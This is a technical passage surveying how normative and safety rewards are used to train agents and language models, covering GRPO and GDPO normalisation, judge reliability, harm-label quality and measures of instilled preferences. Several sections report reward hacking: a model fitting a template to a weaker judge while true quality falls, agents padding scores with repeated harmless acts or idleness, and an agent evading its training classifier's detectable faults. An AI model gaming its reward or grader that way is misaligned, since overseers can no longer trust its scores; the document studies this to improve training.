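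It also matters whether the reward is a verdict or a probability. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer either safe or harmful, and in 87–88% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, every answer got the same verdict, which gave GRPO no training signal. With Jev's probabilities, the share was 70–75%. A trained classifier provides a probability automatically, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses that probability directly as its safety reward. A prompted judge can also provide one if its software exposes the probabilities of its possible replies, as Mu and colleagues' grader did.

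**Cost.** Training needs a verdict on every answer the model writes. One run in Lee and colleagues' experiment produced 76,800 answers, and Jev's verdicts on them cost about $2. A frontier model that reasons at length about each answer would cost far more, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) notes that developers use the smaller commercial models as judges because of speed and volume. Small classifiers are cheaper still. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a fine-tuned classifier outperformed several much larger safety judges on unfamiliar data, but not the strongest. The study had not yet tested it on labels curated by people.

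**Consistency.** A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same score every time, but a language-model judge may not. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used GPT-5-Nano, whose random sampling users can't turn off, and saved each verdict so that later runs would use the same labels. Saving verdicts doesn't help during reinforcement learning, when the answers are always new. A commercial judge can also change when its supplier updates it, although two versions of Jev agreed on at least 98% of items in each of Lee and colleagues' test sets. Different judges agree much less. *Do Encoders Suffice?* reports a kappa of only 0.232 among its judges, so developers who use different judges to train for "safety" may be training for rather different things.

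A classifier learns the kinds of case in its training data, whereas a judge can apply a new written policy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* found that GPT-5-Nano, given a written policy, agreed well with human safety labels, with kappas of 0.838 and 0.766 on two datasets. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that on attacks designed to get past safety training, the best fine-tuned safety judge reached only 0.351, compared with about 0.76 for the general model GPT-4o. These results favour general models on hard or unfamiliar cases, provided the model is good enough. Mu and colleagues' largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and their smallest only 43.8%, and weaker graders led to more over-refusal.

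Combining evaluators has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful answers. The classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of them, but would have missed about three if the two made errors independently. The stronger judges GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed during training. People found these cases hard too, and the two annotators didn't agree that any of the ten was harmful until they settled on a final label.

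Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on labels from 70 crowdworkers, but only people who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers could join, so the labels largely reflect the researchers' view of harm. The values given to a language-model judge in a written policy are easier to inspect, since anyone with access can read the policy. However, the judge's training also affects how it interprets terms such as "judgmental" or "meaningfully helps". Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human supervision with a language model can magnify the model's biases.

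Training a small classifier doesn't remove this influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values, even when trained on the same preference data. The Pythia reward model in Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues' study may therefore reflect both Gemini's preferences and biases from its own pretraining, and reading its training labels would reveal only Gemini's preferences.

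## Why training with a normative signal converges poorly

Al Nahian and colleagues reported that their agents struggled to converge when they added the classifier's verdict to the loss. They gave no cause, and nobody can establish one now without the formula or the learning curves. One possible cause is the penalty itself, since the version Peng and colleagues printed can enlarge an update but never reverse it. The other possible causes could affect many kinds of training with a normative signal, and other experiments provide evidence for each.

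Training can converge poorly in two ways. The policy may never settle. For example, a clerk might help nine customers in ten after 1,000 episodes, one in ten after 1,100 and seven in ten after 1,200. Or the policy may settle on the wrong behaviour, such as standing at the counter all day without stamping or helping. Fluctuation is visible in the learning curve, but the idle clerk's curve can rise smoothly if the reward he learns from favours idleness. Smaller updates and larger batches can steady a fluctuating policy, but if the reward is badly designed, they only make the policy settle on the wrong behaviour more reliably.

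### Scores that are too close together

Al Nahian and colleagues list the classifier's average "normative" and "non-normative" scores for every command in their three games. The difference between the two is a rough moral score for the command. The last column below shows the total reward if a designer multiplies this difference by 50 and adds it to a task reward of 1 for stamping and 0 for anything else.

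| Command | Normative | Non-normative | Difference | Total reward at weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.110 | 5.50 |
| Stamp | 0.361 | 0.271 | 0.090 | 5.50 |
| Wait | 0.368 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 6.65 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 | −4.30 |

Helping scores only 0.020 more than stamping. If helping reduces the clerk's task reward by one point, the weight must exceed 1/0.020 = 50 for helping to give a higher total reward than stamping. But at that weight, waiting gives him a higher reward than helping, and he loses 4.30 points whenever he walks south. He also loses points on average when he walks north, east or west. Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because waiting outscores helping at every positive weight. The clerk does best by stamping when the weight is below about 23 and by waiting when it is above that.

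The sum is only an illustration, and it ignores everything that happens after a single step. Al Nahian and colleagues also normalised these scores, but their agents learned from raw logits. On the same averages, shooting the robbers (0.035) scores better than prompting them to surrender (0.015), yet the agents with multiplied rewards nearly always took the peaceful route, so the averages are at best a rough guide to what those agents learned from.

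A small difference between scores forces the designer to give the normative signal a large weight, which also magnifies the classifier's mistakes, such as its low scores for walking. The classifier also ranks some actions in the wrong order, scoring annoying teammates (0.127) and making fun of others (0.122) above aiding a customer.

A designer could use a threshold to ignore small scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, so that the clerk no longer loses points for walking. But helping also has a small score, so the clerk would no longer be rewarded for it. With an adaptive weight like the one in Dai and colleagues' method, the designer doesn't have to guess the weight, but adjusting it can't correct a ranking that puts waiting above helping.

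Even with a perfect ranking, scores that are close together slow training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this through the variance of the reward across the answers a model is likely to give. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr)^2\right]$$

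"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time training needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}[r]$ is the variance of the reward across the model's own outputs. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. If their rewards differ by 1, the variance is 0.25. If they differ by 0.02, the variance is 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller, so with everything else equal the minimum training time is about 14 times as long. A researcher could easily mistake such slow learning for a failure to converge.

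Razin and colleagues also tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. They then made a copy that ranked every pair of answers identically, and so was perfectly accurate, but whose scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.111. Another reward model ranked only 66.0% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training with this less accurate model raised the true reward considerably faster. Across the reward models they compared, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first epoch's gain in the training reward and 0.83 with that epoch's gain in the true reward. They compared only a handful of models, though, and the advantage of higher variance is greatest early in training. With enough training on an inaccurate reward, the true reward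 levels off sooner and may fall.

The variance also depends on the model being trained, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. A normative classifier's accuracy on a standard test therefore doesn't show whether it can distinguish between the actions a particular agent is likely to take.

The simplest remedy is to multiply all the scores by a constant, but this amplifies the noise along with the signal, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also amplifies the noise. Sampling more answers to each prompt gives a better estimate of the gradient but requires more generation and more verdicts. Razin and colleagues also suggest training the reward model to leave a larger margin between good and bad answers, though they leave this for future work. A normative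 classifier would have to be retrained to do this.

In the extreme case, the signal hardly varies. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) began with a model that already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so the moral reward for its actions fired in under 1% of rollouts and the training curves stayed flat. A designer in this position has to find or write situations in which the model still misbehaves.

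### Verdicts that change with the wording

Because the 2021 games picked each action's description at random, the same action could earn different rewards on different days.

Suppose an acceptable action should earn +1 and an unacceptable one −1, but the classifier mislabels a share $p$ of the descriptions. The reward for an acceptable action then has

$$\text{mean} = 1 - 2p, \qquad \text{variance} = 4p(1-p).$$

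If the classifier makes no errors, its verdicts on a good action have a mean of 1 and a variance of zero. If it mislabels one description in three, the mean falls to 0.33 and the variance rises to 0.89. Errors therefore narrow the gap between the mean verdicts for good and bad actions and add noise to both. The number of verdicts needed to tell good and bad actions apart with a given certainty is proportional to the variance divided by the square of that gap.

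| Share of descriptions mislabelled | Gap between good and bad | Variance | Verdicts needed (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1.70 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 24.3% | 1.03 | 0.74 | 7 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 21 |

The first two rates come from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, in which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum without changing the underlying conflict. They asked four general language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Judging identical text again altered 4–13%, so these edits added little. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. The models chose among five verdicts, and some changes of verdict didn't affect whether the narrator was at fault, so the table probably overstates the noise that a two-way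 label would have.

Point of view affects a normative classifier's verdicts. The comic-strip classifier learned from sentences about "he", while Hendrycks and colleagues put "I" in front of every command. A system that always uses the same form will be consistently biased toward whichever verdict that form tends to produce. More training can average out random errors but not a consistent bias, so the agent may settle on the wrong action.

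This noise could explain why a policy keeps fluctuating, because the critic can't predict which description will come up next. But it can't fully explain the failure in 2021, since agents with multiplied rewards received the same random descriptions and still learned. Those agents' rewards used logits, so a borderline change of verdict altered the reward only slightly. The penalty from Peng and colleagues uses a label of 0 or 1, so every change of label changes the penalty by its full amount. If the version used for the agents kept that label, the same descriptions would have disrupted training more.

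Simple paraphrasing changes the judgments of newer language models much less. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, though ten pairs is a small test. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of medical decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the values in the text changed the decisions far more often, as it should.

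A designer can therefore reduce the noise by using a stronger judge, or by having a small classifier judge several descriptions of the same case and taking the majority verdict. With three descriptions and independent errors, an error rate of 24.3% falls to 14.8%, and one of 7.5% falls to 1.6%, but this takes three times as many classifications. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that unstable verdicts cluster in morally ambiguous cases, so a classifier that misjudges one description of a hard case will often misjudge a second.

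### One verdict for many actions

When a single verdict covers a whole sentence, conversation or episode, it can be correct and still reward or punish the wrong action.

Suppose an agent plays 50-step episodes. At the end of each, it gets a reward of −1 if it stole anything and +1 if it didn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. In half of its episodes it also opens a certain door, for reasons unrelated to the theft. The average reward is −1 for episodes with theft and should be zero for episodes with the door. But a batch of eight episodes includes only about four with the door, and the average of four rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5. Training will therefore often encourage or discourage opening the door half as strongly as it discourages theft. It will also randomly encourage or discourage the agent's other harmless actions. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 takes a batch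 of 200 episodes, which is 25 times as many.

A more direct remedy is to judge each step. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) does this for caregiver agents by assigning credit to individual turns of a conversation as well as to the whole conversation. For the 50-step episode, this means 50 verdicts instead of one, and someone must decide how much weight to give each turn's verdict relative to the final result.

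Frequent rewards have a danger of their own in GRPO. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents a small extra reward at every step for predicting what they would observe next:

$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the quality of the prediction, between 0 and 1. In the sum of these rewards over an episode, all but the first and last terms cancel, so the total cannot exceed $\lambda$. The agents' training collapsed even though this bound suggests that a small $\lambda$ is safe.

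The weakness in this safeguard is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In these experiments it pooled up to 200 steps from a group of episodes before calculating the advantages. If the task reward is the same for all of them, only the extra reward $\lambda x_i$ varies, and its weight cancels out:

$$\frac{\lambda x_i - \lambda \bar x}{\lambda\,\sigma_x} = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sigma_x}$$

A weight of 0.01 then has practically the same effect as a weight of 1. The experiment rewarded prediction rather than good conduct, but the algebra is the same for both. A clerk who hasn't yet found a form to stamp would learn entirely from his moral scores, however small their weight, and if those scores matched the comic-strip classifier's averages, he would learn to wait.

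### What a summed reward hides

GRPO can also lose information when both rewards vary. Suppose a model attempts a task four times, and each attempt earns one reward of 0 or 1 for success and another of 0 or 1 for acceptable conduct.

| Attempt | Task | Norm | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals and succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Behaves well and fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Behaves well and succeeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
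| Steals and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The successful thief and the honest failure both get an advantage of zero, so this group gives no training signal about which to prefer. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that if one adds the rewards before normalising them, GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results:

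$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{task}} - \text{mean}(r^{\text{task}})}{\text{std}(r^{\text{task}})} + \frac{r_i^{\text{norm}} - \text{mean}(r^{\text{norm}})}{\text{std}(r^{\text{norm}})}$$

A further normalisation over the whole batch keeps the size of the updates stable.

Separate normalisation does not help with the four attempts above. Two of them succeed and two behave well, so the thief gets +1 for the task and −1 for the norm, the honest failure gets the reverse, and both still total zero. Their totals differ only if one reward splits the group more unevenly than the other or carries more weight. In the table below, every group contains one successful thief and one honest failure, and the other two attempts vary. The figures leave out the normalisation over the batch.

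| Other two attempts | GRPO, thief / honest failure | GDPO, thief / honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success, dishonest failure | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Honest success, honest failure | −0.58 / −0.58 | −0.73 / −0.42 |
| Honest failure, dishonest failure | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.42 |

With equal weights, the reward with the more uneven split counts for more, because its standard deviation is smaller. In the second group, two attempts succeed but three are honest, so the single theft counts heavily and the thief does worse than an honest failure. In the third group, only the thief completes the task, and he does better than an honest failure. In a hard text game, success may well be rarer than either good or bad conduct, and GDPO with equal weights would then encourage successful crimes more than honest failures. A larger weight on the norm would counteract this, but then the problem of choosing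 a weight returns.

Normalising each reward separately is more clearly useful when good conduct and success conflict. Suppose two attempts succeed by stealing, and two stay honest and fail. The thefts score 1 for the task and 0.03 and 0.01 from a classifier, while the honest attempts score 0 for the task and 1.00 and 0.98 from the classifier. The sums are 1.03, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.98. Their standard deviation is tiny, so GRPO turns meaningless differences of a few hundredths into advantages of 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Separate normalisation gives all four attempts values within 0.03 of zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this amplified noise as a cause of unstable training, along with the tendency of the largest-scale reward to dominate the sum.

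Liu and colleagues' results are encouraging, although none of their tasks had a moral reward. They trained a small model to call software tools correctly and in the right format, running each method five times. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

In another experiment, a model had to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, the reward for correctness began to fall after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it continued to rise. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of answers, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% for GRPO. Before training, the model scored 29.8% and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of answers. GDPO therefore shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

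A simpler fix is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that a small weight stays small. In the tool-calling experiment, this version never learned the required format and scored 0% on it. The GRPO results also can't explain what went wrong in 2021, because those agents used an actor-critic method that doesn't compare groups of answers.

Neither method stops a model from pursuing the easier reward first. In the mathematics experiment, models trained with either method earned almost the full reward for short answers within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. In a text game, harmlessness is probably the easier reward, because an agent can earn it by doing nothing.

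Liu and colleagues found it more effective to give the easier reward only when the model also earned the harder one. On AIME, this raised a larger model's accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of its answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Such a condition is harder to choose for a moral signal. If the clerk gets normative reward only after completing his task, he gains nothing by standing still, but he also gets no more for failing honestly than for failing dishonestly. A designer could instead give the task reward only for acceptable conduct. Theft would then never be rewarded, but an agent that misbehaves in every early attempt would learn nothing about the task. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* shows why a designer might still want this stricter rule. Its version of GDPO treats safety as one of five rewards, so an episode that scores 8 points for the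 goal but violates safety can beat a safe episode that scores 5.

Separate rewards can also make otherwise useless groups of answers useful for training. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a safety judge, keeps every group in which at least one of its three rewards varies. But a group whose normative reward doesn't vary still contains no information about norms.

### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

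The task and the norm may each produce a clear signal but require opposite changes to the same weights. *NeuronGuard* (2026) measured this conflict while fine-tuning language models on a user's task and a safety objective together. In a large fraction of steps, the two gradients had a negative dot product, so a small gradient step to improve one objective would make the other worse.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. When the dot product is negative, it replaces the task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ with

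$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}},$$

and then adds the safety gradient with a chosen weight.

Suppose a network has only two weights, the direction that improves the task is (3, 1), and the direction that improves safety is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2. Adding them gives (2, 2), which improves the task but leaves safety unchanged, because its dot product with (−1, 1) is zero. The correction changes the task direction to (2, 2), and adding the safety direction with a weight of 1 then gives (1, 3), which improves both. The dot product of this update with the original task direction is 6, compared with 8 for the simple sum, so the correction makes the task improve less.

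That version always corrects the task gradient. *NeuronGuard* picks at random which gradient to correct, so neither objective is systematically favored, but a designer who regards safety as a firm limit may not want the two treated equally. Both methods need a separate gradient for each objective, which takes more computation than a single gradient of their sum. Neither method can distinguish a sound moral signal from a noisy one. If the classifier wrongly labels walking as immoral, the correction will stop the task gradient from counteracting that error.

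*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a related method directly to preference data, without a reward model. It reports better trade-offs between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness than other methods without reward models, across several language-model families. It also proves that training converges to a Pareto-critical point, where no small change improves every objective at once. This addresses the problem of a policy that never settles, but many policies can meet the condition, including one that completes the task ruthlessly and couldn't become kinder without losing points.

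### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

Reward over-optimisation is the clearest case of training that converges on the wrong behaviour. The learned reward keeps rising or stays high while the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or falls.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from simulated driving. The agent is a small network, not a language model. It receives 40 numbers about an imminent collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two students without training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes, and a reward model learned their preferences. The agent was then trained with PPO on a reward that combined this model's output, weighted 0.7, with basic safety rules, weighted 0.3. In each of the 200 scenarios, the correct answer was set by the utilitarian rule of minimising casualties.

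The learned reward levelled off while the true utility continued to fall. The agent ended with 42.5% accuracy on the test scenarios and never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of all scenarios. Without the learned reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

It is unclear how much of this is over-optimisation. Mbrice and colleagues say the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, but also that it faithfully learned the raters' liking for self-sacrifice. If the raters did prefer self-sacrifice, the agent was optimising a different moral view from the one the researchers scored. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets a final test score beside the best point on a training curve. With only two raters, one person's habits could have shaped the reward.

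The evidence for language models is better. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model on a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

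The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias would only shift its curve up or down. It couldn't make that curve fall while the weaker judge's rose. The model's answers also became more uniform late in training, which suggests it had found a template that scored well with the weaker judge. These criteria concerned the quality of answers rather than morals, but the propositions that Mu and colleagues used to grade safety have much the same form, so they may well be open to the same kind of exploitation.

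An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to such a decline. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them all correctly. Errors matter when they favour behaviour that training can exploit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) identifies errors among the highest-scoring answers as the main danger. In its analysis, a reward that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly gets close to the best possible result with moderate optimisation, even if it misjudges the rest.

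Classifiers that learned mainly from clear cases may recognise murder reliably but still give a poor training signal once an agent has stopped committing it. The agent is then choosing among actions such as helping, stamping and waiting. The comic-strip classifier's average scores for those three are within 0.05 of one another and in the wrong order.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A template that satisfies one criterion then doesn't earn a reward every time. Late in training, this raised the scores given by the stronger judge by up to 3 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions, without requiring extra calls to the judge. But it only slowed the decline. On the science questions, the 8-billion-weight model still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with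 21.5 without the remedy. The method also needs a list of criteria, so it wouldn't work for a classifier that gives a single score.

Developers can instead retrain the reward model on new human judgements as the language model changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain and needs more human labels.

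Stopping training early is simpler. Yang and colleagues' medical model peaked around step 240 and got worse over the remaining 360 steps. But GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't show the decline, and the judge that did costs 20 times as much per token, so they used it only once every 20 steps.

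## How to tell whether a preference was instilled

An agent prefers acceptable conduct if it keeps choosing acceptable actions when the game, the wording or the stakes change. A better score after training is weaker evidence of such a preference, because the agent may only have learned to avoid certain words or to do very little, and depending on what the score measures, it may not reveal this.

| Measure | Example | What a better score shows | How it can improve without better conduct |
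|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of the model that guided the agent | *Patronus* | The agent does more of what that model approves | The agent exploits the model's errors |
| Human labels | GPT-2's stories | People see fewer violations in a sample | The text becomes vague or meaningless |
| Share of normative actions | TextWorld games | Acceptable actions make up more of the total | The agent repeats harmless actions |
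| Annotated harm | Jiminy Cricket, MACHIAVELLI | The agent causes fewer events labelled harmful | The agent plays badly or dies early |
| Harm per unit of progress | Jiminy Cricket | The agent does less harm for the progress it makes | The agent makes more progress |

Repeating kind acts easily inflates an agent's normative share. An agent that performs eight kind acts and two harmful ones has a share of 80%, while one that gives 80 compliments and harms five people has a share of 94%. A raw count of harm, on the other hand, favours agents that don't get far. In the MACHIAVELLI games, Mujtaba and colleagues found that language-model agents committed fewer violations than the agent trained to score points, but scored far fewer points.

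### Grading with the training classifier

CMPS, the Jiminy Cricket agent with a moral penalty on its choice of action, almost never chooses a command that its classifier scores above the threshold. If Hendrycks and colleagues had graded it with that classifier, it would have looked nearly perfect. But its immorality score, based on the labels in the games' source code, was 1.90 per episode, 61% of the score for the agent without the penalty.

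Using the same classifier for training and grading is circular because training removes the faults that the classifier can detect and leaves the others. Suppose an agent commits 100 harmful acts and the classifier detects 70. If training eliminates those 70, the classifier's count falls to zero while 30 harmful acts remain. If the agent instead replaces the 70 with harmful acts that the classifier misses, the count also falls to zero, but the agent still commits 100.

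An independent grader can reveal whether an agent has only learned to satisfy its training classifier, if the grader makes different mistakes from the classifier. Designers should therefore train the grader on different labels and not tune the agent against it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses a panel of four language models to grade 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each judge reads everything the agent did and rates the severity of any violation from 0 to 5. The benchmark takes the median rating, excluding any judge's rating of its own runs.

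The median limits the influence of one eccentric judge, and the exclusion prevents a model from favouring itself. Neither helps when most of the judges share a blind spot, as the safety judges that Lee and colleagues tested often did. Another option is to use human-written standards. *MoReBench* (2025) provides more than 23,000 such grading criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios. But these criteria assess a model's reasoning, and a model can reason well about a theft in a test and still steal in a game.

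### Harm per unit of progress

Hendrycks and colleagues divided harm by completion so that an agent couldn't look good merely by getting stuck. But the ratio can also rank a more harmful agent above a less harmful one:

| Agent | Harms | Completion | Harms per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2% | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 4% | 1.5 |

Agent B did 50% more harm but has the better score. That ranking may be fair if the game required the two extra harms, but B would get the same score if it committed them for no reason.

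The published results show the same pattern. The human experts in Jiminy Cricket did more than seven times as much harm as CMPS, but their harm per percentage point of progress was 0.14, compared with 0.52 for CMPS. In Phan and colleagues' *TextQuests* results, giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the official hint booklets raised its harm score from 15.9 to 25.6. Its progress rose from 23.2% to 60.6%, so its harm per percentage point fell from 0.69 to 0.42.

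The ratio is also misleading when completion is close to zero. In *Starcross*, the agent without a penalty scored 10.76 for immorality and −0.09% for completion, a ratio of about −120. Taken literally, this would be its best result in any game. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging immorality and completion over all the games before dividing.

Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. This avoids penalising an agent for surviving longer, but it also lets the agent improve its score by waiting. Ten harms in 100 steps is a rate of 0.10, and another 100 steps of doing nothing would halve it.

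Comparing agents at the same level of progress is more informative. Hendrycks and colleagues did this by calculating what each agent would have scored if they had stopped it after a given number of actions. CMPS did less harm than the original agent would have done if stopped at the same level of progress, so its improvement didn't come merely from doing less. They also found that harm rose steadily during an episode while progress slowed, so the same agent can get a worse ratio of harm to progress just because its episodes last longer.

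### How reliable are the harm labels?

These comparisons assume that the labels record harm correctly. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the Jiminy Cricket labels on 210 game states, randomly selected from those the original annotators had marked as morally significant. They showed crowd workers each state with the 15 preceding turns and collected five annotations per state.

| Question | Result |
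|---|---|
| Did workers consider the situation morally salient? | 81% |
| Did they agree with the label on whether it was good or bad (its valence)? | 67% |
| Did they also agree on whether it affected the player or others? | 50% |
| Did they agree on the full label, including severity? | 24% |

The workers often disagreed with one another too. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.30 for valence and 0.17 for the full label. Any two workers agreed on valence 83% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 76% agreement if this figure and the alpha use the same definition of agreement.

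The original labels may be right even where the workers disagreed with them. The annotators marked breaking into a house as bad whatever the circumstances, while the workers judged it in context. Most of the 71 workers were white and politically liberal, so another group might have answered differently. The sample included only labeled events, so it can't show how many harms the annotators missed. It also came from a program that played the games perfectly, so it can't show how well the labels cover the strange things a weak agent does.

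Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded by ignoring severity in their main results. They report that including it wouldn't have changed any of the trends they discuss.

Small differences between agents remain doubtful. GALAD, the agent with the morally weighted action generator, had a harm score of 1.26, compared with 1.48 for CMPS. If people rejected 28% of the harms recorded for GALAD and 39% of those recorded for CMPS, both scores would fall to about 0.9, which is quite possible given that people reject about a third of the labels overall. The reduction from 2.35 for the agent with no moral signal to 1.48 for CMPS is much less doubtful. To cancel it, people would have to reject about 48% of the first agent's harms and only 18% of those recorded for CMPS.

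Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this problem, because every run used the same labels. The standard deviation of each agent's overall score was at most 0.1, but that doesn't measure labelling errors.

### Preference or habit

Even perfect labels would show only what an agent did in the tested situations. Trying the agent in a game it hasn't seen can reveal more, but only if a habit and a preference would lead to different actions there. For Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model, that game was Defective Coordination, where defecting gives the higher total payoff.

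Rewording the options and changing their order tests for habits tied to the prompt, such as the tendency of Tennant and colleagues' models to favor a familiar action name. Newer evaluations routinely check for such habits. *ABHBench* (2026) separately measures how much the order of the options affects a model's moral and non-moral choices. For its 2026 dashboard of model values, the Center for AI Safety presents every pair of options to the model in both orders. A model that always picks the first option then chooses each option once, so it appears indifferent between them.

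A model may also just agree with whoever is speaking. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tests this with 2,000 questions from ETHICS, the dataset used to train the CMPS classifier. It measures whether social pressure moves a model toward or away from the dataset's answer. If a model prefers that answer, people should find it easier to talk the model into it than out of it. A model that merely complies would shift about equally in both directions.

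A harder test is to make the agent sacrifice more of its other goals when it acts morally. An agent that cooperates out of habit may keep cooperating regardless, while one that weighs a preference for cooperating against its other goals should stop at some point. A designer would want to know how much the agent will sacrifice before it stops.

### When ethics and payoffs diverge

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine language models in situations where behaving well costs money. They didn't train the models, so the study measures preferences the models already had. The same design would also work for testing an agent trained with a normative classifier.

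Each model played two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone equally. Each game had a neutral version and three moral ones, in which the model had to report its earnings honestly to a business partner, protect users' privacy or manufacture a safe cleaning product. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in half the configurations a player whose earnings fell below 20 went bankrupt. Each model played all 32 configurations (2 × 4 × 2 × 2) five times.

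The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates. In the public goods game, it is the average share of the required amount that the model pays. The relative payoff is 100% if the model always takes the most profitable option and 0% if it always takes the least profitable.

| Model | Morality, neutral version | Morality, moral versions | Relative payoff, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
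| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions than in the neutral version. The neutral version shows how much a model cooperates without a moral reason. Qwen's score rose by only 8 points, but GPT-4o's rose by 48, so a general habit of cooperating can't explain most of GPT-4o's behaviour.

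Bankruptcy risk lowered every model's average score, drastically in some configurations. When its competitor always respected users' privacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in only 1.7% of rounds with the bankruptcy rule. DeepSeek-R1 paid 88.4% of its share toward safe cleaning products when its competitor also paid, but only 5.8% once it could go bankrupt.

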